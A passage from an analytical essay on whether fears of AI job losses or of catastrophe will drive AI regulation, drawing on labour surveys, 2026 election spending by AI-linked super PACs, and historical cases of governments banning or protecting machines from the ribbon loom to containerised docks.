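Some readers objected that people worried about extinction had worked hard to bring about the events of 2023. One suggested looking at places where those people had less influence. China had regulated deepfakes and generative AI, and the European Union had drafted its AI Act before extinction became a common topic. But key parts of Biden's order did seem to reflect what safety campaigners wanted. Kingdon's account is compatible with both views, since a government may want to do something about AI without any prompting and then use whichever draft is available. A policy window can also open for opponents, as it did when Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025,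 on his first day back in office.

### What threatened workers ask for

Goldhaber's route to regulation depends on workers whose jobs are threatened demanding limits on the technology. They might want benefits or tariffs instead, or they might vote for a party that promises to remove everyone in power.

Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three early studies by Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Zhang gave people evidence that automation threatened jobs far more than immigration or trade did, but they still opposed both. The information also did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for future disruption, according to Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019).

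One explanation is that workers blame the wrong cause. *Misattributed blame* argues that people threatened by automation often blame globalisation, and then demand policies that do little to help them. If so, job losses from AI could lead to higher tariffs rather than AI regulation.

The Institute for the Future of Work's *Technological risk and policy preferences*, by Gallego and co-authors, found that a worker's exposure to automation did not predict whether they wanted government to slow technological change or increase redistribution. The researchers speculated that few politicians had publicly connected automation with the need for redistribution. They also suggested that people in routine jobs, who are less willing to adapt, tend to prefer preventing change to being compensated for it.

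Much of this work predates chatbots, and reading that robots may take jobs is different from watching software do your own. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Anelli and co-authors that came closer to the second experience by showing workers a video of a language model performing the core task they did most often. The video affected their support for restrictive policies, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. This is good evidence for the mechanism Goldhaber had in mind, in which professionals turn against the machine after seeing it do their work.

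Other studies found weaker effects, or effects on support for other policies. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, showed people news about technology's effects on either routine or white-collar work. On average the news changed support for regulation only modestly, though people who knew more about technology responded strongly. According to *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), Golin and Rauh (2022) found that information about automation raised support for redistribution, the opposite of the result with the videos. Vandenbroeck reports that voters in two countries, whatever their party, rated retraining first and AI regulation second among a list of remedies. Perhaps a vivid threat to their own jobs makes people demand limits on AI, while general news makes them demand help, but nobody has tested the two side by side.

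Battiston and colleagues also measured whether people act, which most surveys don't. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation from a fictitious politician, and a control group read none. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The researchers then offered everyone a choice of petitions on Change.org. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, and around 3% did.

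The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, but the optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness to sign any petition by about three points. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why politicians had been slow to take up the subject, since a party that starts a debate about AI can't be sure it will mobilise anyone. The survey was done well before the AI incidents of 2026, and these effects may have changed since.

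### Votes that go elsewhere

Workers who don't ask for a policy may still change how they vote. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig studied western Europe and found that people more vulnerable to industrial robots were more likely to support the radical right. Financial self-interest alone does not easily explain this, because many of these parties do not offer more generous benefits, and benefits have not prevented the shift in countries that provide them.

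Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, thinks part of the answer is that work provides more than pay. He surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where he also works. Only 26% valued their job mainly for its pay and benefits. A fifth of workers said they would keep their job rather than leave it for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary. Among people who expected AI to damage work in their industry, those who valued their job for its purpose, company or status showed the sharpest rise in political pessimism and in the belief that the system is rigged. These are correlations, and pessimistic people may expect worse of both AI and politics. If Jacobs is right, though, many voters could still be angry even if adjustment aid fully replaced their lost income.

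Anger becomes a political demand on AI only if a party takes it up, and the radical right has not done so. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for mentions of AI and related technology, used a language model to pick out the 5,317 speeches that dealt with work, and checked its coding against human judgments. Radical-right speakers, like mainstream conservatives, described AI as an opportunity in at least 80% of the speeches that took a clear view. Radical-left speakers called it a threat in about nine speeches out of ten.

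Chueri and Törnberg also sorted the responses that speakers proposed. Investment in AI and help for firms adopting it made up 55.2% of mentions, regulation and restriction 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation, which includes unemployment insurance and basic income, 2.3%. So legislators who worry about AI and jobs talk far more about controlling the technology than about paying people who lose out. That fits Goldhaber's expectation better than the older research does. But the regulation and restriction category runs from a worker's right to an explanation up to a moratorium, and most of its measures would not affect frontier models.

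Speeches about AI and work still made up less than 1% of parliamentary speech in 2026, although the share of AI debate that touched on work had risen from 18% to 34% in three years. Parties in government were more inclined to promote AI than parties in opposition, so a party that wins office by attacking AI may be less critical of it once in government.

### Fewer openings and few dismissals

Evidence that AI is putting people out of work would strengthen the job-loss concern. By late 2026 that evidence was patchy, and most of it was about young workers.

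*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the American study that gets most attention, used payroll records for millions of workers up to June 2026. It found no widespread job loss. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers, and the gap had widened steadily over the previous year. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers. The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people for these jobs, not because more young people left or lost them.

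The gap narrows when the researchers account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI existed. National surveys show a smaller effect than the payroll data. The researchers present the numbers as early indicators and do not claim AI is the cause.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no rise in unemployment among new American graduates in the summer of 2026. Both results could be right, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take another job. Programming would then employ fewer young people while unemployment stayed the same.

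European results are just as mixed. In Germany, full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed occupations fell by 14% between mid-2022 and early 2026, from about 279,000 to 239,000, according to ABC Color's *Los jóvenes, los primeros en notar el impacto de la IA* (2026), citing a study by the ifo Institute in Munich. Total employment in the same occupations rose by 1.8%. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) compares this with an analysis by the EU agency Eurofound, which covered all 27 member states and found no disproportionate effect on the young. Eurofound classified occupations by how much their workers use AI, while ifo looked at how much of the work AI could do. Eurofound's age range also runs up to 29, which might hide a problem among the youngest.

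*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) tracked Danish firms that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025, their employment had fallen 11% further behind its earlier trend than employment at firms without AI. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less rather than laying people off. These firms employ too few people for the change to show in Denmark's total employment.

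Canadian data give the best reason to doubt that AI is driving the decline in youth hiring. Between 2022 and 2026, hiring of young people slowed more in jobs with little exposure to AI (from 4% to 3.3%) than in jobs that AI might replace (from 3.2% to 3%), according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Tariffs, immigration and overhiring during the pandemic may all have contributed to the decline.

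Surveys of employers and workers also suggest that dismissals because of AI are rare. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI* reports no widespread displacement. Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru* reports that, in the same survey, 11% of employers that use AI had cut staff over the past year, and 9% of those said AI was the main reason, or about one AI-using employer in a hundred. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, not yet peer reviewed, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 9% said AI had helped them get promoted. A survey of workers may miss people who lost a job and have not found another.

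These patterns weaken the case that job loss will move governments. A fall in hiring, like job cuts made by attrition, leaves no dismissed workers to complain. The lawyers and doctors whom Goldhaber expected to lead the resistance are mostly experienced workers, and experienced workers have so far kept their jobs, so their fears, like fears of catastrophe, are about the future.

The two concerns would grow in different ways, however. Governments publish employment figures every month, so if AI starts to destroy jobs on a large scale, the evidence will build up automatically. There is no such statistic for catastrophic risk, so officials learn about it through warnings and near misses. Experts have to interpret these, and a company can describe a near miss as a test that went wrong. Several such incidents occurred in 2026, and they probably did more to draw political attention to AI than any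 employment figure. Public attention may fade if a year passes without another.

### The organised players

Workers usually turn fears about job loss into political pressure through unions, which can use dues to pay for lobbyists. But only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union, and few of the office jobs that young graduates apply for are unionized. Unions' best-known success against AI was the contract Hollywood's screenwriters won in 2023 after striking for almost five months, which set terms on how studios may use AI to write scripts. Such a contract binds only the studios that sign it, so it places no obligations on AI developers.

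Employees of AI companies are a much smaller group, but they have unusual leverage because AI companies compete fiercely to hire them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to a political committee that opposes strict regulation and planned to give another $25 million. He dropped the second donation after many OpenAI employees protested, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Their protest kept as much money out of the campaign as a large union might hope to contribute.

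Brockman's money went to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as it does not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Its other main donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes it as an imitation of the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake. The strategy is to use a very large fund to punish candidates who favour rules its donors oppose, and so deter others from supporting such rules. Leading the Future has one affiliate for Republicans and another for Democrats.

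Public First, on the other side, supports candidates who want stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) found that half of the money raised by Public First's political committee came from Anthropic. This does not quite match Wilson's picture of entrepreneurial politics, in which a campaigner speaks for a scattered public against industry, because here an AI company is helping to pay for the campaign to regulate AI companies. Anthropic's leaders may sincerely fear a catastrophe, as they say. They might also benefit from rules that their company can meet more easily than its competitors can. A large donor with either motive solves Olson's problem, because the campaign does not have to collect ten cents from each of 300 million people.

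| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Money raised (Scripps News) | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the 2026 midterms (NDTV Profit) | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected (NDTV Profit) | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary (NDTV Profit) | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

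### The November 2026 midterms

Leading the Future has the better record in the table, but this is weak evidence of its influence because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Two of its 48 races were also undecided when NDTV Profit published the figures. A harder test was the race of Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law as a state legislator. In June he lost a Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. Politicians may well have taken his defeat as a warning, which was the purpose of the spending. But the committee supporting him spent almost twice as much as the one opposing him, so money alone can't explain the result.

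Both networks then mostly stayed out of the general election. According to HR NEWS, The Intercept found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. The Intercept's reporter thought the industry had pulled back after seeing how voters felt about data centres and AI. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports instead that Leading the Future considered primaries better value because voters there know less about the candidates.

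The big exception was Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Two industry-linked committees spent $4.8 million on her, and she lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier. Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of the industry, spent more than $1 million opposing Jimmy Gomez, a California congressman who also lost. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, two of the legislators behind the country's most sweeping state AI laws, won seats in the House with Public First's help.

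These results are easy to over-interpret. The Democrats won decisively across the country, so a Republican backed by the AI industry had a poor chance anyway. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that several winning Democrats campaigned against data centres, a complaint that has more to do with electricity bills than with extinction or unemployment. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, far above the 21% who had put AI among their top five issues in October. The exit poll combined AI with data centres and did not make voters choose between issues, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

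The election cannot be credited to either concern alone. Jon Ossoff, re-elected as a senator from Georgia, talked in his victory speech about technology billionaires who build bunkers while warning of human extinction. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, wanted to protect "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". Both men combined the two concerns with resentment of the very rich, and that combination may be what wins votes.

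The campaign money did not buy reliable allies. Byron Donalds received more than $2 million worth of advertising from Leading the Future and won the governorship of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser who works for a progressive advocacy group, expected members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than the industry's spending, according to the syndicated report in NDTV Profit.

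Even so, a member who fears the voters has only one vote. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump could veto whatever passed. Those obstacles help an industry that wants no new federal duties. But UA.News identifies whether a single federal system should override state AI laws as a central dispute between the committees, and an override would also need 60 votes. Until Congress passes one, the states can go on writing their own rules.

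## What states did when machines threatened jobs

Workers have asked governments for protection from machines for more than 400 years. Most early petitioners could not vote, so their cases provide little evidence about elections, but enough time has passed to see what each government did and what happened to the machine. It is harder to tell how long a rule delayed a machine, because nobody can observe when the machine would have spread without the rule. The best alternative is usually to compare with a nearby place that had the same machine and no rule.

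### Ribbon looms and the stocking frame

The ribbon loom let one weaver make several ribbons at once. According to LoveToKnow, an Italian abbé named Lancellotti wrote that it was invented in Danzig around 1530, and that its inventor was secretly strangled or drowned because the loom seemed to threaten ordinary weavers' livelihoods. The story is shaky because the 1530 date assumes that Lancellotti wrote in 1579, before he was born. His book came out in 1636 and describes a machine that a witness had seen about fifty years earlier, which would put it in the 1580s.

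The later bans, which Karl Marx lists in *Capital* (1867), are better documented. Ribbon weavers rioted in Leiden, and the Dutch authorities restricted the loom from 1623 until 1661, when they allowed it under certain conditions. Cologne banned it in 1676. The Holy Roman Emperor banned it throughout Germany in 1685, a successor renewed the edict in 1719, and Saxony did not openly permit the loom until 1765. These measures limited deployment, and the German ban formally lasted eighty years.

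The loom spread anyway. It had reached London by 1610, and England never banned it, though London weavers rioted in August 1675 and destroyed at least 85 looms belonging to 24 owners, according to Philobiblon's *The early industrial revolution*. Weavers in Basel, where the emperor had no authority, rebuilt a Dutch version around 1670, and Historisches Museum Basel credits that loom with finally giving them an edge over their French competitors. Banning the loom may have kept German ribbon weavers in work for longer, but it did not delay the loom's adoption in Europe as a whole.

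According to legend, Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent for the stocking frame, a knitting machine he is thought to have invented in Nottinghamshire in 1589, because it would make beggars of her poor subjects. Conversable Economist's *The Story of William Lee and His Knitting Machine* (2019) takes the story from Gravener Henson's history of the trade, published in 1831, more than two centuries later. Henson reported it as hearsay. He was also a leader of the knitters and had spent years asking Parliament to protect them, so the story suited his cause.

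The queen did not ban Lee's knitting frame, even if she did say it. A patent was a royal monopoly, and without one Lee could still build frames, as could anyone else. Cochrane (2019) reads the episode as a sign of how regulated the economy was, since an inventor's first move was to seek a monopoly. *William Lee and the Stocking Knitting Frame* suggests other reasons for the refusal, including public complaints about monopolies, bad harvests and unrest. Lee moved to France and died poor in 1610. His machines were soon common in London and Nottinghamshire, according to Science Museum Group's *William Lee*, and in 1657 Oliver Cromwell's government gave the framework knitters a charter. The refusal may have delayed the trade by a few years, but there is no clear evidence that it did.

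### The Luddites

The Luddites, who began breaking machines in 1811, included knitters who worked on descendants of Lee's frame. In Nottinghamshire they objected less to the frame itself than to employers who used it to make shoddy stockings and hired untrained people to run it cheaply. In Yorkshire the rioters were croppers, skilled men who trimmed finished cloth with heavy shears, and they attacked machines that did the same job.

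The croppers could appeal to a 1551 statute that banned the gig mill, a machine for raising the surface of cloth before trimming. Textile workers petitioned Parliament to enforce the statute, but Parliament suspended it from 1803 and repealed it in 1809. In 1812, Henson campaigned for a bill to regulate the knitters' trade. A weakened version passed the Commons, but the Lords rejected it.

That year Parliament did pass the Frame Breaking Act, which made destroying a stocking frame a capital crime. The government sent about 12,000 troops to the disturbed counties, and the authorities hanged dozens of Luddites, according to Atlas Obscura. The response fits none of the four kinds of intervention, because the state was protecting the machines from the workers.

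Between 1806 and 1817, the number of gig mills in Yorkshire rose from 5 to 72, and the number of mechanical shears from 100 to 1,462, according to figures from the time in E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963). By 1817, more than a third of the county's 3,378 shearmen had no work. If the riots slowed the spread of the machines, the effect is too small to see in these figures.

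### Captain Swing

English farm labourers used to earn up to half of their winter income by threshing, which meant separating grain from its husks by hand with a flail. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and later versions let a worker thresh about five times as much with horse power and ten times as much with water power. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot. The unrest spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on officials. Rioters had attacked 514 threshing machines by the end of the year. Farmers also received threatening letters signed by a fictitious Captain Swing.

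Some local magistrates informally limited deployment by advising farmers to put their machines away and pay higher wages. But in December 1830 the Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, told magistrates to resist such demands, arguing that machines deserved the same legal protection as any other property. The army put down the riots, and courts sentenced 252 people to death. The government executed 19 of them and transported about 500 people to Australia.

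Bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed to the unrest, so historians have long argued over how much the machines mattered. Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to measure this in *Rage against the Machines*. No census of threshing machines exists, so they searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers from January 1800 to July 1830 for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements, which either offered a farm with a machine for sale or rent or listed a manufacturer's customers. They added machines mentioned in official surveys of farming and matched the combined data to records of riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with at least one recorded machine and 13.6% in parishes with none.

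That comparison alone cannot show that machines caused riots. Farmers may have avoided buying them where labourers were already rebellious, which would hide part of the effect, or something else may have encouraged both machines and riots. The researchers needed a factor that changed the number of machines but did not affect unrest in any other way, which statisticians call an *instrument*. They chose heavy, clay-rich soil. Early machines were worth using only on wheat, which was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay because the soil held water. Farmers on clay therefore sowed less wheat and bought fewer machines, for reasons unrelated to their labourers' anger.

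The data fit this reasoning. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and far fewer riots. The two groups did not differ in poor relief, population density, the share of land under cereals or the amount of unrest before 1830. Using only the differences in machine numbers that came from soil, Caprettini and Voth estimated that one extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots. A simple comparison of machines and riots gave fewer than 0.4.

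The estimate of 6.5 is hard to take literally when the average parish had 0.3 riots. Undercounting of machines probably explains much of its size. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had ever appeared in the advertisements, so each recorded machine stands for several unrecorded ones. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. The method would also mislead if soil affected riots other than through machines. For example, wheat farms needed many workers at harvest and few in winter, so winter hardship might have been worse in wheat districts even without machines. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers calculated that their result would lose statistical significance only if such a direct effect made up about three-quarters of the total.

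Machines provoked less unrest where labourers had other ways to make a living. The association between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers once kept animals. Voth said in the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020) that the case shows why welfare systems matter, since they let society adopt productive technology without the losers suffering too much. On that view, aid to displaced workers removes a reason to resist machines and could make them spread faster.

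### Whether the riots slowed the machines

According to an abstract of the same study, often dated 2017, adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that rioted. If so, violence slowed the spread of machines, which petitions failed to do. But the abstract of the published article does not include this claim.

The claim of a slowdown comes from Caprettini and Voth's October 2019 revision, which kept the original's series number and, misleadingly, its publication date of January 2017. The abstract of the original version does not mention a slowdown, and the claim was no longer in the abstract by their draft of 9 December 2019.

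The October 2019 revision tested the claim, first by counting inventors who registered patents in the decade after the riots. A parish 32 kilometres from a broken machine, the average distance, had a third more inventors than a parish where riots occurred. The researchers then counted threshing and mowing machines advertised in eight sample years between 1832 and 1853, and found 42% more in a parish at an average distance from the riots than in one where riots occurred.

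This evidence is weaker than the evidence on what caused the riots. It relies on distance and statistical controls, without an instrumental variable, so the riot areas may have been falling behind for other reasons. A farmer whose neighbour's barn had burned down also had good reason not to advertise a threshing machine he owned. The analysis leaves out parishes near manufacturing centres, where inventors registered three-quarters of all patents. The patent records stop in 1843, so only the advertisements support the word "decades". Finding fewer machines in a given year also does not establish how long any delay lasted.

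The published article supports the claim that threshing machines caused riots. It doesn't test what happened to the machines afterwards, so it is not evidence that the riots slowed their adoption. The researchers don't say why they dropped that test, but they may have cut it for space, since the journal publishes only short papers. The historian Eric Hobsbawm argued in 1952 that threshing machines never returned on anything like their old scale, so a local slowdown remains plausible. Fear of arson, not government policy, would have caused it, because the government supported the machines' use.

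### The automation scare of the 1960s

In the United States, the recession of 1960–61 pushed unemployment to about 7% as factories were installing automatic machinery and offices were buying computers. Trade unions pressed for a shorter working week to share the remaining work. In February 1962, President John F. Kennedy told reporters that the major domestic challenge of the decade was to maintain full employment while automation replaced men.

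President Kennedy opposed a shorter work week and signed the Manpower Development and Training Act in March 1962. The act paid for retraining, at first mainly for experienced workers whose skills had become obsolete. As the economy recovered and those workers found jobs, officials redirected much of the money to young and poor people who had never had a steady job.

In 1964 Congress also created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, whose members included the car workers' leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson of the computer maker IBM. Its 1966 report concluded that technology eliminates jobs but not work. It recommended a guaranteed minimum income and a large programme of public employment, but Congress adopted neither. By then unemployment had fallen to about 4%, and the fear of losing jobs to machines had faded as it fell.

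The episode produced adjustment aid and a study. Nobody in government seriously proposed restricting computers, and government action did not delay their adoption. The episode is the closest precedent for the present worry about AI and jobs, because people feared a general-purpose technology that threatened many occupations at once. Workers were spread across so many occupations that they had no single machine to oppose.

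### Firemen without fires

American railway workers wanted something much narrower, a minimum number of people on each train. From the early twentieth century, their unions persuaded states to require this through *full-crew laws*. Arkansas passed one in 1907. Crews often prevented accidents in that era, when brakemen might have to work brakes by hand and flagmen walked back to warn following trains.

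Firemen on steam locomotives shovelled coal and watched the boiler. Diesel locomotives required neither task, but under a 1937 contract the railways agreed to keep firemen on most of them, and full-crew laws required firemen in some states. The unions said that a second person in the cab improved safety, while the railways called it paying people to do nothing.

The dispute nearly caused a national strike in 1963. Congress imposed arbitration, and the arbitrators allowed the railways to eliminate about 90% of firemen's jobs on freight and yard diesels, mostly by not replacing people who left. After more litigation and bargaining, a 1972 agreement phased out most of the rest. The rules kept firemen employed for decades after their work disappeared, but did not noticeably slow the adoption of diesels, which had replaced almost all steam locomotives in the United States by 1960. Diesels saved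 enough on coal, water and repairs to be worth buying even with a fireman on board.

The argument has since moved to whether a freight train needs a second crew member. In 2013 a runaway oil train, which a lone engineer had parked for the night, killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The US Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person minimum in 2016, though it conceded it had no conclusive data on whether smaller crews were less safe. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 under President Trump, lost a court case over the withdrawal, and issued a two-person rule, with exceptions, in 2024 under President Biden. The mining company Rio Tinto has run freight trains without crews on board in Western Australia since 2018. American rules may have slowed the use of such trains in the United States, but they did not prevent companies from developing them.

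### Docks from 1960 to 2025

The shipping container threatened dockers' jobs because a crane could move in minutes what a gang took hours to carry by hand. In 1960 the dockers' union on the American Pacific coast, led by Harry Bridges, agreed to give up rules that required unnecessary labour and to let employers introduce machinery. In return, employers paid about $29 million over five and a half years for early retirement and guaranteed earnings, and promised not to lay off registered dockers. The government had little part in the deal. The companies that gained from the machinery paid for the adjustment aid, which probably sped up the adoption of containers.

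British dockers resisted for longer. Marc Levinson's *The Box* (2006) describes how their union refused to handle containers at London's new Tilbury terminal from 1968 until 1970. Shipping lines instead used Felixstowe, a small port about 100 kilometres up the coast that was outside the national scheme protecting dockers' jobs. Felixstowe grew into Britain's largest container port, and the union's refusal barely delayed the arrival of container shipping in the country.

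The International Longshoremen's Association struck ports on the American Atlantic and Gulf coasts for three days in October 2024. The strike ended with an offer to raise wages by about 62% over six years, but automation remained in dispute until January 2025. President-elect Trump took the union's side in December, saying the money saved by automation was nowhere near the harm it did to American workers. The contract that members ratified in February 2025 bars fully automated terminals until September 2030 and guarantees staffing for some new semi-automated equipment. The previous contract, from 2018, had also barred full automation.

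Together the two contracts prevent full automation for at least twelve years at the ports they cover. The union won this substantial local delay without a law, helped by a president's public support and its ability to close every major port from Maine to Texas. Rotterdam opened an automated terminal in 1993, and Los Angeles and Long Beach also have them, so the technology has continued to improve elsewhere.

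### Job protection in the language of safety

Politicians who protect jobs often say they are protecting the public. In New Jersey, Irving Reingold opened a large self-service petrol station and undercut his rivals on price. Competing station owners pressed the legislature for a ban, and in 1949 it banned self-service petrol through the Retail Gasoline Dispensing Safety Act. Oregon passed a similar ban in 1951, and its legislature later justified it with a long list of dangers, including fire, slippery ground and toxic fumes.

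The safety argument may be sincere, since petrol does burn and a train crew can prevent a crash. But by the 1980s motorists in other states were filling their own tanks without a wave of fires, and the bans on self-service stayed. Oregon's lasted 72 years, until a shortage of workers helped to end it in 2023, leaving New Jersey as the only state with a general ban.

The safety label probably helps such rules last, partly because courts defer to legislatures on safety. Reingold challenged New Jersey's law, and the state's highest court upheld it in 1951. Railways repeatedly challenged the Arkansas full-crew laws, and in 1968 the US Supreme Court upheld them again, even though the railways had persuaded a lower court that the laws did little for safety. The justices held that weighing conflicting evidence is the legislature's job. Repeal is also politically riskier when a rule is labelled a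 fire-safety measure rather than a subsidy for station attendants, because legislators who vote for repeal risk being blamed for the next fire as well as annoying the attendants.

Presenting a job-protecting rule as a safety measure did not always keep it in force. Voters repealed full-crew laws, which set minimum train crews, in California in 1964 and Washington in 1966, after railways campaigned on the cost of unnecessary crew. Firemen kept their jobs on diesel locomotives for as long under a private contract as under safety laws. People also remember the longest-lasting rules, and nobody has compiled a list of those that legislators dropped after five years. The safety label probably makes a rule harder to overturn in court, but the rule's political survival seems to depend more on whether its beneficiaries stay organised and its costs stay small. New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol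 cost motorists a few cents a gallon, and many liked staying in the car.

### How often states stopped a machine

In most of these cases the state either helped the workers adjust, limited the machine in some places, or sided with its owners.

| Case | What the state did | Kind | Delay where the response applied | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribbon loom, from 1623 | Bans | Deployment limit | Decades on paper | In use in London and Basel |
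| Stocking frame, 1589 | Refused a monopoly | None | None clear | Lee moved to France |
| Luddites, 1811–16 | Troops and executions | None | None visible | |
| Captain Swing, 1830–32 | Troops and executions | None | Unknown, possibly years | |
| Automation, 1960s | Retraining and a commission | Adjustment aid | None | |
| Diesel firemen, 1937–72 | Crew laws, then arbitration | Deployment limit | Job kept for decades, diesel not delayed | |
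| Pacific docks, 1960 | Left it to a private deal | Adjustment aid (by employers) | None | |
| Atlantic docks, 2018–30 | President-elect backed the union | Deployment limit (by contract) | At least 12 years for full automation | Rotterdam automated in 1993 |
| Self-service petrol, from 1949 | Bans | Deployment limit | 72 years in Oregon | Normal in other states |

The murder in Danzig is the only limit on development in any of these stories, and it may never have happened. But these are famous cases, and most come from Britain and the United States, where governments were unusually friendly to industry. Cases from other countries challenge the pattern more strongly.

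France banned importing Indian printed cotton and printing cotton at home from 1686 to 1759, longer than any other European country. Historians usually explain this as protection for older French textile industries, though Crosby (2015), a doctoral thesis, disputes that it was a sustained policy of that kind. Because the ban covered production, French printers had little chance to improve their methods legally for 73 years. Printers in Switzerland and elsewhere carried on, so the ban delayed the technology's development much less than it delayed France. After the ban ended, a German, Christophe-Philippe Oberkampf, founded the best-known French works.

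More recently, India reserved a growing list of products for small firms, partly to preserve labour-intensive work. The list began in 1967, eventually exceeded 800 products, and was not fully abolished until 2015. A 1985 law also reserved certain textiles for handlooms, although power-loom owners widely ignored it. These were national limits on deployment that lasted for decades in one of the world's largest economies. They kept Indian factories small but did not stop the development of better looms abroad.

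The case closest to a real limit on development is California's mechanical tomato harvester. Engineers and plant breeders at the University of California developed the machine and a tomato tough enough to survive it. Growers adopted the harvester within a few years of losing access to Mexican contract labour at the end of 1964, and tens of thousands of pickers lost work. In 1979 lawyers for farm workers sued the university for spending public money on research that served large growers. By early 1980 Bob Bergland, the US Secretary of Agriculture, had announced that his department would stop funding research whose main effect was to replace willing workers with machines.

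In this case a government decided not to develop a technology in order to protect jobs. University research on farm machinery declined afterwards, but cheap immigrant labour also reduced growers' interest in machines, so the effect of the decision is hard to isolate. The decision had what effect it did because fruit and vegetable growers were too small a market for private companies to replace the lost public research. The suit against the university failed on appeal, and no law ever forbade private companies to build harvesters.

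### Weavers, lawyers and anaesthetists

A reader commenting on a Transformer article argued that these precedents are a poor guide to AI. Like Goldhaber, the reader thought the professionals whom AI threatens have far more political influence than the Luddites had.

The older cases offer some support for the idea that states responded more to workers' influence than to how badly they suffered. Ribbon weavers in German towns won bans on the machines through their guilds, which often had a say in town government. The labourers of 1830 had no vote and no legal way to stop a machine, and the government sent the army against them.

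Machines have threatened professionals' jobs too. Sedasys, a single-purpose device made by Johnson & Johnson, sedated patients during routine procedures such as colonoscopies without an anaesthetist giving the drug, at a fraction of the usual cost. The American Society of Anesthesiologists opposed it on safety grounds. The US Food and Drug Administration rejected it in 2010, against the advice of its expert panel, and approved it in 2013 only for healthy patients and with an anaesthesia professional immediately available. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in 2016 because too few hospitals had bought it. The anaesthetists may have been right about the risk, and the regulator may have acted on the medical evidence alone, but a small profession got the outcome it wanted.

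Optometrists won a similar fight in South Carolina in 2016, when the legislature passed the Eye Care Consumer Protection Law, which barred prescriptions based on online eye tests alone. Governor Nikki Haley had vetoed the bill, saying it would stifle competition, but legislators overrode her. In 1983, Indian bank employees, white-collar workers with strong unions, negotiated limits on computers that lasted about a decade.

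Lawyers have the most political influence of all, but they did worse when software first competed with them. In January 1999 a federal judge in Texas ruled that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people write their own wills and contracts, amounted to practising law without a licence, and banned its sale in the state. A committee that the Texas Supreme Court appoints to police unauthorised practice had brought the case. Within months the Texas legislature, many of whose members were lawyers, exempted such software from the definition of legal practice as long as it carried a clear notice that it was no substitute for an attorney.

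## What states did when a technology seemed dangerous

States have seldom protected jobs by stopping anyone from developing a machine. They have gone further when a technology seemed dangerous. Governments have halted bomb tests and cut off funding for virus research, and a few countries have given up nuclear power. These restrictions lasted anywhere from months to decades, and their duration seems to have depended heavily on who wanted them.

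### Bomb tests in the open air

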